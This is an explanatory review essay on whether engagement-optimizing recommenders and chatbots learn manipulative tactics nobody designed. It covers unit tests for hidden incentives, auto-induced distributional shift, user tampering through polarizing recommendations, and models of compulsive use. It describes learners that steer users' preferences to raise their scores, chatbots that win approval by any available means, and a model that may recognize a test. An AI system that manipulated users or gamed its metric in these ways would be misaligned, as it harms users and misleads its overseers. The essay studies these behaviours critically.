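# Whether engagement-maximizing learning systems discover compulsion tactics without design intent

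## What would count as a compulsion tactic that nobody designed?

Engagement-maximizing learning systems are computer programs that decide what to show or say to people and adjust those decisions to increase engagement, using measures such as clicks, watch time, messages sent, session length and return visits. They rank social media posts, time phone notifications, pair opponents in online games and, in some products, shape a chatbot's replies. Critics often accuse the makers of such products of building in tricks that keep people hooked. But a system that learns by trial and error may also find a trick on its own if the trick increases engagement, and its makers may never notice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argued that nobody could rule this out, because researchers had neither an agreed definition of manipulation nor reliable tools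 for measuring it.

A compulsion tactic is a pattern of system behaviour that increases use without a matching gain in enjoyment or in what the user would endorse. One could arise without a designer through the steps between the choice of a metric and what appears on the screen.

### How a metric becomes behaviour

A product team usually looks for a measurable substitute for something it cannot observe, such as whether viewers are satisfied. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and staff of companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviour that arises in ordinary use and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Surveys would get closer to satisfaction, but platforms have many orders of magnitude more clicks than survey answers. After picking a metric,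 the team builds a change, tries it on past data, and then runs an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of the product on live users. It may also set guardrails, limits on how far other metrics may fall.

YouTube's suggestions once favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded thumbnails that exaggerated what the videos contained. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) announced a switch to favouring the time people spend watching, on the reasoning that viewers who watch more are happier with what they have found. That inference may well hold on average, but a learning system gets the same credit for raising watch time whether or not it holds for a given viewer.

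A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user from a large stock. It typically narrows the stock to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, scores each one, and shows the top scorers. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, gives the scoring rule for its main feed:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user will take action i on the post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author, and wᵢ is that action's weight. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. A model estimates the probabilities from each user's history, and the company has removed every hand-engineered feature, so no employee tells the system what sort of post to look for.

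People set the weights in a ranking system, but they don't have to choose which posts will do well under them. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that in the 2023 documentation of Twitter's ranking code, a reply that the post's author answered had the weight of 75 retweets, and a like had the weight of half a retweet. In the weights that X released in August 2026, copying a post's link counts as much as 40 likes, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

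A bandit is a simpler learner that balances trying different options against repeating the best one so far. The name comes from a gambler trying to work out which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best. An app with five wordings for a reminder can send each to a few thousand people, then send most people the wording that draws the most taps, while occasionally trying the others in case tastes change.

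Reinforcement learning (RL) covers more ambitious cases. It trains a policy, the rule by which a learning system turns what it has observed into its next action, by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Often the learner maximizes a sum of rewards over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A myopic learner has γ = 0 and optimizes only the immediate reward. Suppose one video holds a viewer for 10 minutes today and leaves tomorrow's session at its usual 10. Another holds the same viewer for only 8 minutes but ends on an unresolved question, and tomorrow's session runs to 15. The myopic learner compares 10 with 8 and shows the self-contained video. A learner with γ = 0.9 compares 10 + 9 = 19 with 8 + 13.5 = 21.5 and shows the one with the loose end. Nothing in this arithmetic separates a viewer who comes back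 because the series is good from one who comes back irritated and unable to leave it alone.

So a system with a long horizon can learn tactics that take time to work. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, though it might over many. Short horizons don't guarantee good behaviour, since a misleading headline increases engagement immediately.

Chatbots arrive at the same result through a different training process. A language model first learns to continue human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then judge its answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers that the second model rates highly. Developers can add signals from ordinary users, such as thumbs up, or choose between versions by how often people return. Carroll and colleagues think that such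 training, without other constraints, probably rewards winning approval by any available means. For example, a confident tone could win approval for a wrong answer by making the error harder to notice.

### Three candidate tactics

A variable reward arrives at unpredictable times or after an unpredictable number of actions. Someone who opens an app ten times in an afternoon and finds a friend's message twice, with no way of telling when, is receiving variable rewards. An app could create this pattern by holding messages back and releasing them irregularly. Animal research gives some reason to expect this to work. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue followed by a reward every time, even though the reliable cue predicts the reward better.

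A curiosity hook is a teaser or cliffhanger that withholds information so that the user continues. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a rash, then say there is one warning sign most people miss and ask whether the user would like to hear it, instead of naming the sign.

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's choices cause. For example, a man joins a video site for chess lessons, and the site keeps mixing in clips of players losing their tempers. After some months he skips the lessons and looks for the clips. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, explain why a system might learn to cause such shifts. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Many shifts are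 harmless or welcome. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises well changes what its pupils believe and can do, which is its purpose.

### Why use can rise without enjoyment

People often engage with things they do not value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of replying to a post out of anger, clicking on an item only to find out what it is, and watching addictive videos out of temptation.

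In psychology, Robinson and Berridge separate "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward and especially of the cues that announce it, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but experiments can separate them. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine (a chemical messenger in the brain) in the regions under study never chose to eat, yet their faces showed normal pleasure when they tasted a sweet solution. In an experiment that found the opposite split in people, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless, but kept pressing the cocaine button more. And in a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So something can have gone wrong even when people enjoy a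 reward as much as before, if their urge for it has outgrown their enjoyment.

Applying this theory to apps is a bigger step than popular accounts tend to suggest. Robinson and Berridge developed it for drugs and extend it, with some brain-imaging support, to some people with compulsive gambling, binge eating and similar problems. The evidence for social networking sites is thinner. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, liking scores explained 5.3% of the variation in time spent on the sites, and wanting scores explained a further 2.1%. People who reacted more strongly to the sites' logos checked the sites more often and reported more wanting (a correlation of 0.21 in both cases), but they did not report significantly more liking or spend significantly more time. These correlations are small and cannot show causation, but they suggest that long hours alone are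 poor evidence of compulsion and that frequent checking may be a better sign.

A compulsion tactic does not have to produce addiction. It is enough that use goes up and the user gets nothing comparable in return.

### Three tests

To identify a compulsion tactic that nobody designed, researchers must show that no person chose the tactic for its effect (the design test), that the system adopted it because it raised the engagement metric (the selection test), and that it keeps users engaged without a matching benefit to them (the benefit test).

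A tactic passes the design test if it arose without design intent, meaning that nobody decided to include it because of its effect on users. Choosing a metric that later leads a system to select the tactic does not count as design intent, though this does not clear whoever chose the metric of blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. Most familiar web design tricks fail the test because designers generally craft them by hand, as with subscriptions that take one click to start but a long search through menus to cancel. Such tricks still count as designed even if an A/B test later confirms that they work.

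YouTube's old misleading thumbnails are harder to classify. YouTube staff neither made nor wanted them. Video makers designed them to get clicks, and some lived on the proceeds. Business Insider reports that a YouTube manager remembered a caller who had quit his job to make such videos and feared for his mortgage after the metric changed. Because video makers designed the thumbnails, they don't count as a tactic that nobody designed, though the platform's tendency to promote them arguably does. Timing matters too, because a team that discovers why a feature works and keeps it for that reason then has design intent, even if it had none at the start.

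It can be impossible to tell from outside a company whether anyone designed a tactic. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines manipulative chatbot behaviour by its observable effect on users, "whether intentional or emergent". That is a sensible rule for protecting people, but it means that a catalogue of manipulative replies, however long, cannot be used to determine whether they were designed.

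The selection test is whether the metric produced the behaviour. A learner trying out options will sometimes hit on a manipulative one by accident and then drop it. Angry posts may spread mostly because people share them, with the ranking having little effect. A language model can also learn manipulation by imitation, because novels and web pages are full of it. A companion chatbot that pleads with a departing user to stay may be reproducing a scene from fiction, in which case nobody designed the plea and no engagement metric selected it. It is convincing evidence of selection if the same system uses the tactic less when trained on the same data towards a different metric. Researchers can also change the simulated users so that the tactic stops working, and see whether the learner abandons it with further training.

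Many striking examples may fail the benefit test because people like the feature. Viewers of a good serial, for instance, enjoy its cliffhangers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, assumes that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, though it models what people choose and does not measure their welfare. The assumption is easier to accept for a service that people pay for and can cancel than for a free one. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a platform that looks far enough ahead can nearly maximize both engagement and user benefit by recommending risky items that a few people will love alongside safe popular ones. But the policy that achieves this explicitly takes user benefit into account, and the same result is not assured for a policy that counts only engagement.

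Asking users only partly settles whether a tactic counts as compulsion. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants manipulative and neutral chatbot replies side by side. Most resisted the manipulation where they recognized it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it felt comforting, convenient or entertaining. Their answers don't settle whether they are victims or satisfied customers. Answers are even harder to interpret when the system has changed what users want. The man who came for chess lessons may sincerely say he enjoys the tantrums, but he says so because the system changed his preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking again later whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers can conflict, and someone then has to decide which to accept.

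### The ladder of evidence

Studies of the question differ in how far they get, and it is useful to picture them on a ladder with four rungs.

The lowest level of evidence is an argument or proof that the system has an incentive to use a tactic because it would raise the score. This is the easiest evidence to produce and the least informative, because a learner may never act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues stress this point when they separate present, revealed and pursued incentives. The learner may have too little data or capacity, or training may settle on another way of scoring well.

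The next case is simulation, in which a learner finds the tactic by interacting with artificial users. The design and selection tests are easiest to apply here because researchers can inspect everything and rerun the training with a different metric. However, the researchers also wrote the users. If they wrote users whom a recommender can hook, then from a recommender that hooks them they learn something about learning algorithms but little about people.

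An experiment in which a learning system steers real people removes that doubt but raises others. The task may be short and artificial, and the researchers may have picked a reward that reinforces steering.

The top rung is a deployed system that does the same to its ordinary users. This case matters most, but its evidence is the hardest to interpret, because designers, learners, content makers and users all act at once and the company holds the records. Carroll and colleagues observe that owners rarely permit research that might embarrass them, and that Twitter's 2023 code release left out the trained model. X has since published a small trained version of its ranking model and, in August 2026, its working weights. Outsiders can now see much more of what that feed rewards, but they still can't tell whether its users are glad of the result.

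## Why would a system trained on clicks start to change its users?

Suppose a news site has 100 readers who visit equally often, and its owners score the recommender on how often it correctly predicts a reader's next click. Fifty readers always click on football. The other fifty click on football or politics at random, with equal probability. A recommender that always predicts football is right for 75% of clicks, and no amount of further data would improve that. But if the second group stops visiting or loses interest in politics, the same prediction is right every time, so the score rises to 100% without the recommender having learned anything about its readers.

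Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating, because the system changes the task instead of solving it. The developers asked for accuracy but did not say how the system should achieve it. In principle they could write a score that rates every possible method, but there are far too many methods to cover. Training on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, since a system can also earn more approval by making people easier to please.

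### Learning and steering

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates the two routes to a better score with an identity. Call the site's old model φ and its new model θ. Readers produce one set of clicks, D(φ), while the old model chooses their articles, and another set, D(θ), once the new model does. If Risk means average prediction error, then

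Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning lowers the first term on the right, which is the new model's error on readers as they used to be. Steering lowers the bracket, which is the change in error caused by the change in readers. For the football site, the first term is 25% and the bracket is −25%, so the total is zero. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) points out that a firm minimizing the whole sum does at least as well as one that only learns, because it can also push people towards more predictable behaviour.

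Krueger and colleagues call what happened to the readers auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's users or data that the system's own behaviour causes. Snowfall creates a distributional shift for a crash-prediction model trained on summer roads, but the shift is not auto-induced, because the model didn't cause the snow. An auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when drivers brake in response to a collision alarm and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

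The football site could have gained from either of two kinds of shift. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. For example, an outlet publishing inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in how a given user responds to the same content, which is how an induced preference shift appears in the data. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it, and they presume that such readers will also take more interest in similar stories.

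A site's predictions can become more accurate because its readers' preferences have changed or because its least predictable readers have left, and an accuracy score doesn't separate the two. The difference matters for compulsion, because driving some readers away doesn't necessarily change what the others want. It may still affect newcomers, who find an artificially uniform crowd.

### When a learner acts on an incentive

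An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner does perform the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

Machine learning researchers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model could do very well on a test by memorizing the answers, so researchers keep the test questions out of its training data. The incentive to memorize the answers still exists, but the model never gets a chance to act on it during training.

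In the news example, an incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. Training can hide this incentive if it doesn't expose the algorithm to the effect of today's recommendations on tomorrow's audience. Even when training reveals the incentive, the algorithm may not drive readers away if, for instance, changing the tastes of those who stay increases its reward more.

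Hiding the incentive to change users' tastes doesn't prevent a recommender from changing them by accident. Krueger and colleagues still often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the system for keeping tastes fixed, which would give it an incentive to stop users from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

The obvious way to hide long-term incentives from a learner is to make it myopic. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expected myopic learners to be safer, because they have no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later, but also to perform worse, because someone else has to judge which actions will have good long-term results. The 2020 experiments tested whether a learner behaves myopically when its developers intend it to.

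### The prisoner's dilemma against oneself

A learner may leave users alone because the incentive to change them is hidden from it or because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

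In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the one before. It cannot observe what it did last time.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2, from −1 to −1/2 after a defection and from 0 to 1/2 after a cooperation. But cooperating raises the next reward by 1, whatever the agent then does. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

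Cooperating reduces the learner's reward by 1/2 now and increases it by 1 at the next step. A learner with discount factor γ values that later gain at γ, so it should cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and defect if γ is below 1/2. A myopic learner, whose γ is 0, should always defect. The test is designed to catch cooperation, which corresponds to a recommender that accepts a worse result today to put its users in a more profitable state tomorrow.

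A second test uses only prediction. In each round, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average penalty in the current round but removes the first number's variance from the penalty in the next, so it lowers the total penalty over time if that variance is large enough. A model fails the test if it makes a larger error than necessary in one round because that error makes the next round easier to predict.

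### Which learners failed

The plain learners passed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plain learner was REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. Defecting earns a higher reward in either row of the payoff table, so the updates make defection more likely.

Carlsmith's intuition in *Scheming AIs* (2023) is that such an algorithm reinforces good choices within a situation but does not reinforce the policy that led to that situation. He was not sure that this always holds. If the agent can't tell which row it is in, and the size of each update depends on how far the reward exceeds expectations, arriving in the good row could reinforce cooperation, at least at first. In the 2020 experiments, the plain learner rarely cooperated for long.

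Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a group of learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Engineers use this method to get better models without tuning every setting by hand. Each learner still had γ = 0, and the payoffs stayed the same. But when the groups were large and copying was frequent, the agents often learned to cooperate. The predictor in the second test also began to make worse predictions than it could have made. A large group is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

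Q-learning failed without any such outer loop. This algorithm estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here it took a random action 10% of the time. Because γ was 0, its estimates were averages of the immediate rewards. In the paper's main set of five runs, three agents settled into cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

That proportion overstates the effect. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The experimenters had also made cooperation more likely by starting each agent as if it had just cooperated and giving it one invented memory of a defection that paid −1/2. Without this help, the agents always learned to defect. The cooperation did, however, continue in runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary Q-learning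 would produce non-myopic behaviour.

### How a myopic learner comes to look far-sighted

One explanation for the failures under population-based training is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their own objective covers. To isolate this mechanism, the experimenters replaced the copying procedure with an outer loop that maximized the total reward in each interval. As the explanation predicts, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

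But population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step and scored them on that step alone. A longer time-scale can't explain this result. The second mechanism is correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in the lower row, where rewards are higher.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. None of them looks ahead, and each score covers only one step. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so a copy of it replaces a neighbour. At the next step the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2 because it had just defected. If we follow the payoffs one step further, both defectors earn −1/2, the cooperators still earn 0, and the copying starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

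The same correlation misleads Q-learning. If both rows were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would correctly defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly encounters the cells where its current and previous moves match, and there the reward is −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection yields 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting until the agent switches. Repeated defections then yield −1/2, which lowers the estimate until the agent cooperates again. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

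A recommender might make this mistake with real readers. Suppose it shows angry posts mainly to people who have acquired a taste for them by seeing many already. The average click rate for angry posts will be high, but partly because of earlier recommendations. A system that compares these averages will favour angry posts for everyone, and more people will acquire the taste.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found similar behaviour in a different game. Two Q-learners each had two dollars and chose whether to put them into a shared pool that multiplied the money by a factor between 1 and 2. Keeping the money was always the better choice for each player, and neither remembered past play. Yet in 100 simulations at each setting, they learned to cooperate, with lapses, when the factor was high. This is further evidence that Q-learning can settle on an action that a one-step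 calculation would reject, though it isn't a replication, because here two learners were affecting each other.

### Horizons hidden in ordinary training

Developers can also lengthen a learner's horizon without noticing. Carlsmith calls the unit that seems natural for developers to reward, such as one conversation, the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the span over which training actually pushes the model to optimize results, which may be longer. In his example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps whichever does best in the last game. An agent that gives up points in early games to do well in the final one has an advantage, even if every game counts as a separate episode. Product teams that keep whichever version of an app wins an experiment also create an outer loop of selection. Carlsmith expects such loops to exert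 much weaker pressure than the updates within training, though this depends on the details.

The choice of metric can have the same effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a recommender that predicts how long the whole session will last if it shows a given video, then shows the video with the longest predicted session. The paper notes that YouTube was optimizing session watch time in this way in 2016. The system looks myopic because it picks one video at a time and never plans a sequence, but the length of a session also depends on the videos it recommends later.

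After deployment, engineers retrain the predictor on the sessions it produced, and the new predictor chooses the next round of videos. This cycle has the same two steps as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how well the current policy does in the long run, then uses those estimates to improve it. With accurate enough estimates, repeated retraining therefore converges on the policy that a full reinforcement learner would choose. The system's effective planning horizon is the longest period its metrics cover, so a myopic system trained to predict monthly retention may act as if it were planning a month ahead.

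Accurate estimates are hard to get, though, because users and videos keep changing, and platforms filter and rearrange the results to add variety. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect in practice.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see whether learners that failed the unit tests would also change an audience. At each step, the program draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the reader will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The reader then clicks according to the interests of their reader type.

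Each recommendation changes two things. The reader type's loyalty rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

Its interest in that article's topic also rises by 0.003, whether or not the reader clicked. The program then rescales the interests so that the others shrink. The first rule produces covariate shift, and the second produces concept shift.

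The researchers ran 20 trials. In each, 20 learners started with identical copies of the readership, and every 10 steps population-based training replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. For comparison, the researchers ran the same trials without the copying. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but the readers' interests and the make-up of the readership both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The readership typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

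Comparing learners with the same accuracy is more informative than comparing how fast their readers drift, since a recommender that learns more quickly may also affect its readers more quickly as a side effect. Above about 60% accuracy, learners from population-based training had caused more drift than ordinary learners, which suggests that more of their score came from changes in their readers. Below 60%, they had caused less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. If that holds outside the simulation, a system that passes a check for this behaviour while weak could fail it once better trained.

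The researchers wrote the shift into the environment, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality", so the shift itself is not a finding. They found that the training method changes how far a system exploits such a shift when the metric stays the same. This result depended on the reader types starting out about equally common and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

The simulation also falls short of showing compulsion. Its learners were scored on how accurately they predicted clicks rather than on how many they got, and it did not model readers' enjoyment, so it could not show people using a system more than they enjoyed it.

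### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates moves on before the benefit arrives, so a rival receives it instead. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating now lowers a learner's chance of being copied.

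In the unit tests, context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a group of ten learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation.

Moving learners between copies of the simulated news site made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed the learning. The researchers think this is because each copy's readers develop their own tastes, so what a learner has discovered in one copy may be wrong in the next. A real platform would have the same problem, because it cannot obtain 20 identical populations and people in different groups talk to one another. Path-specific objectives avoid the need for copies by changing what the learner gets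 credit for.

### Extensions of the argument

Later theoretical work generalized the first step of the argument, that the system has an incentive to change its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied simple settings in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. They proved that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than is possible without it, causing the change is the best policy over any sufficiently long horizon.

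The person need not approve of the influence, either before or after it happens. In one of their examples, where preferences can change back, a system can either leave someone alone or influence him. In his original state of mind, he rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence makes him rate both options higher, at 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced, but only while it continues. A system that maximizes the ratings he gives at each moment will keep influencing him, because 20 is more than the 5 he would give once he returned to his original state. Yet in both states he would rather be left alone.

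*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company can learn about people in general from users whom its predictions have already affected. In the worst case, existing users come to fit the predictions while the wider population moves the other way. An app's owners would then mistake rising accuracy for a better understanding of people, when they had only made their current users more predictable.

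The unit tests are harder to extend to language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes using the prisoner's dilemma to check whether such models take account of how their outputs will affect what happens next. But the test was meant for learning algorithms, and a trained model has already learned a great deal from text. If a prompt explains the payoffs and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. Further training with a myopic reward would give a clearer result, though the model may recognize the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, where the model would have less to imitate.

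## Do simulated recommenders learn to make users compulsive or extreme?

The recommender in the 2020 news simulation was scored on accuracy and did not plan ahead. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) instead used reinforcement learning to train a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible over 30 political articles, shown to simulated readers whose opinions shift with what they see. The recommender learned to show left-wing readers right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, because doing so made them keener on left-wing articles later.

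### What tampering adds to influence

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs, so Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics even though their records are identical. A causal model of recommendation therefore needs a variable for the reader's actual interests and opinions, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call θ. Recommenders rarely try to estimate this variable, though Carroll and colleagues estimated it in a 2022 simulation.

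A recommendation can then lead to reward by two routes:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → θ → later clicks → reward

Developers want the system to use the first route, but the second exists wherever articles can change people's minds. Tampering is "learnable" if shifting θ in some direction would raise the expected reward. An algorithm "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. These definitions roughly match Krueger and colleagues' distinction between an incentive that is present and one that is pursued.

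The second definition separates tampering from ordinary influence. A site that shows a man football because he clicks on football may well deepen his interest, but it isn't tampering if it would have shown him football anyway. Tampering also differs from falsifying the score, because the system counts every click correctly but changes the people who click.

### Thirty political articles

Each simulated reader has separate probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. These start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a strong left-winger, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1 for a moderate one, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for a centrist. Two right-wing readers mirror the left-wing ones. When a partisan is shown an article from the other side, the program multiplies the probability of clicking on the partisan's own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, but caps that probability at 0.75. The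 centrist's probabilities never change. Each click gives the recommender a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the reader clicked on.

Tampering could increase total clicks if, for example, the factor were always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left-winger. Seven right-wing articles would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the probability of a click on a left-wing article to its ceiling. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of almost 18. The gain depends on how many articles are left to show. The first right-wing article loses an average of 0.3 clicks and adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on each later left-wing article, so on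 its own it increases the total only if at least eight of those follow. A learner that maximized only immediate clicks would never show it to a reader it had correctly identified as left-wing.

The trained recommender did something very similar. It showed left-wing readers mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their political leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers and gave centrists what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four types of reader not included in training, among them extreme partisans.

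Kasirzadeh and Evans used simple Q-learning instead of the deep version that large platforms would use, because the simple version provably converges on the best policy. Their result is therefore good evidence about which policy is best in their small simulation, but weaker evidence that an industrial system would find an equivalent policy.

Tampering may have added little reward. A crude policy that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the best-performing source received similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner settled on tampering every time they retrained it, even though a safer policy did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarizes partisans by accident and benefits from it.

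They also inferred exploitation from the shape of the policy. Based on their own definition, a more direct check would be to retrain the system with the polarizing factor fixed at 1 and see whether the middle phase disappears. The results for centrists come close to this check, because nothing the recommender shows can move them and it doesn't act to do so.

Opinions can also bunch together without tampering. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), placed each simulated user's beliefs on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A user's belief moves in proportion to d(1 − d²), where d is the distance from the user to an article, so articles less than 1 away attract and more distant ones repel. Users who click too rarely leave. One of the recommenders was a hand-written rule that explored for 25 recommendations and then always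 showed the category with the highest click rate. Nearly all of the 1,000 test users stayed for 500 recommendations, and they ended up in seven narrow bands of belief. The rule would have behaved the same way if nobody's beliefs could change, so it wasn't tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

A polarized reader clicks more because the articles have become more interesting to them, which isn't compulsion. A model of compulsion needs users who do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) divides the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and measures welfare by the second. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

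The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The user gets value from 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the forward-looking self is finished, but the session continues until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Expected session length T and net benefit S are therefore

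T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self anticipates all this and stays away if S would be negative. With v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising p has the following effect:

| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform kept making its content more moreish, engagement would triple and then fall to zero when the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

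Session length can't show whether this is happening. With p = 0 and q = 0.8, the average session is also five items, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 1. Moreishness isn't always bad, either. If more moreish items are also more valuable, so that v̄ = 3 + p, the user's net benefit is highest when p is about 0.29, but engagement is highest when p is about 0.85, where the net benefit is again zero.

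More generally, when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of tutorials where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement works well. For example, if every item is worth 3 and p never exceeds 0.05, the user loses at most 0.16.

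The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but harms them because it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so the harm requires no design intent. Because the model has no learning algorithm, it shows only that an incentive exists, which is the weakest level of evidence.

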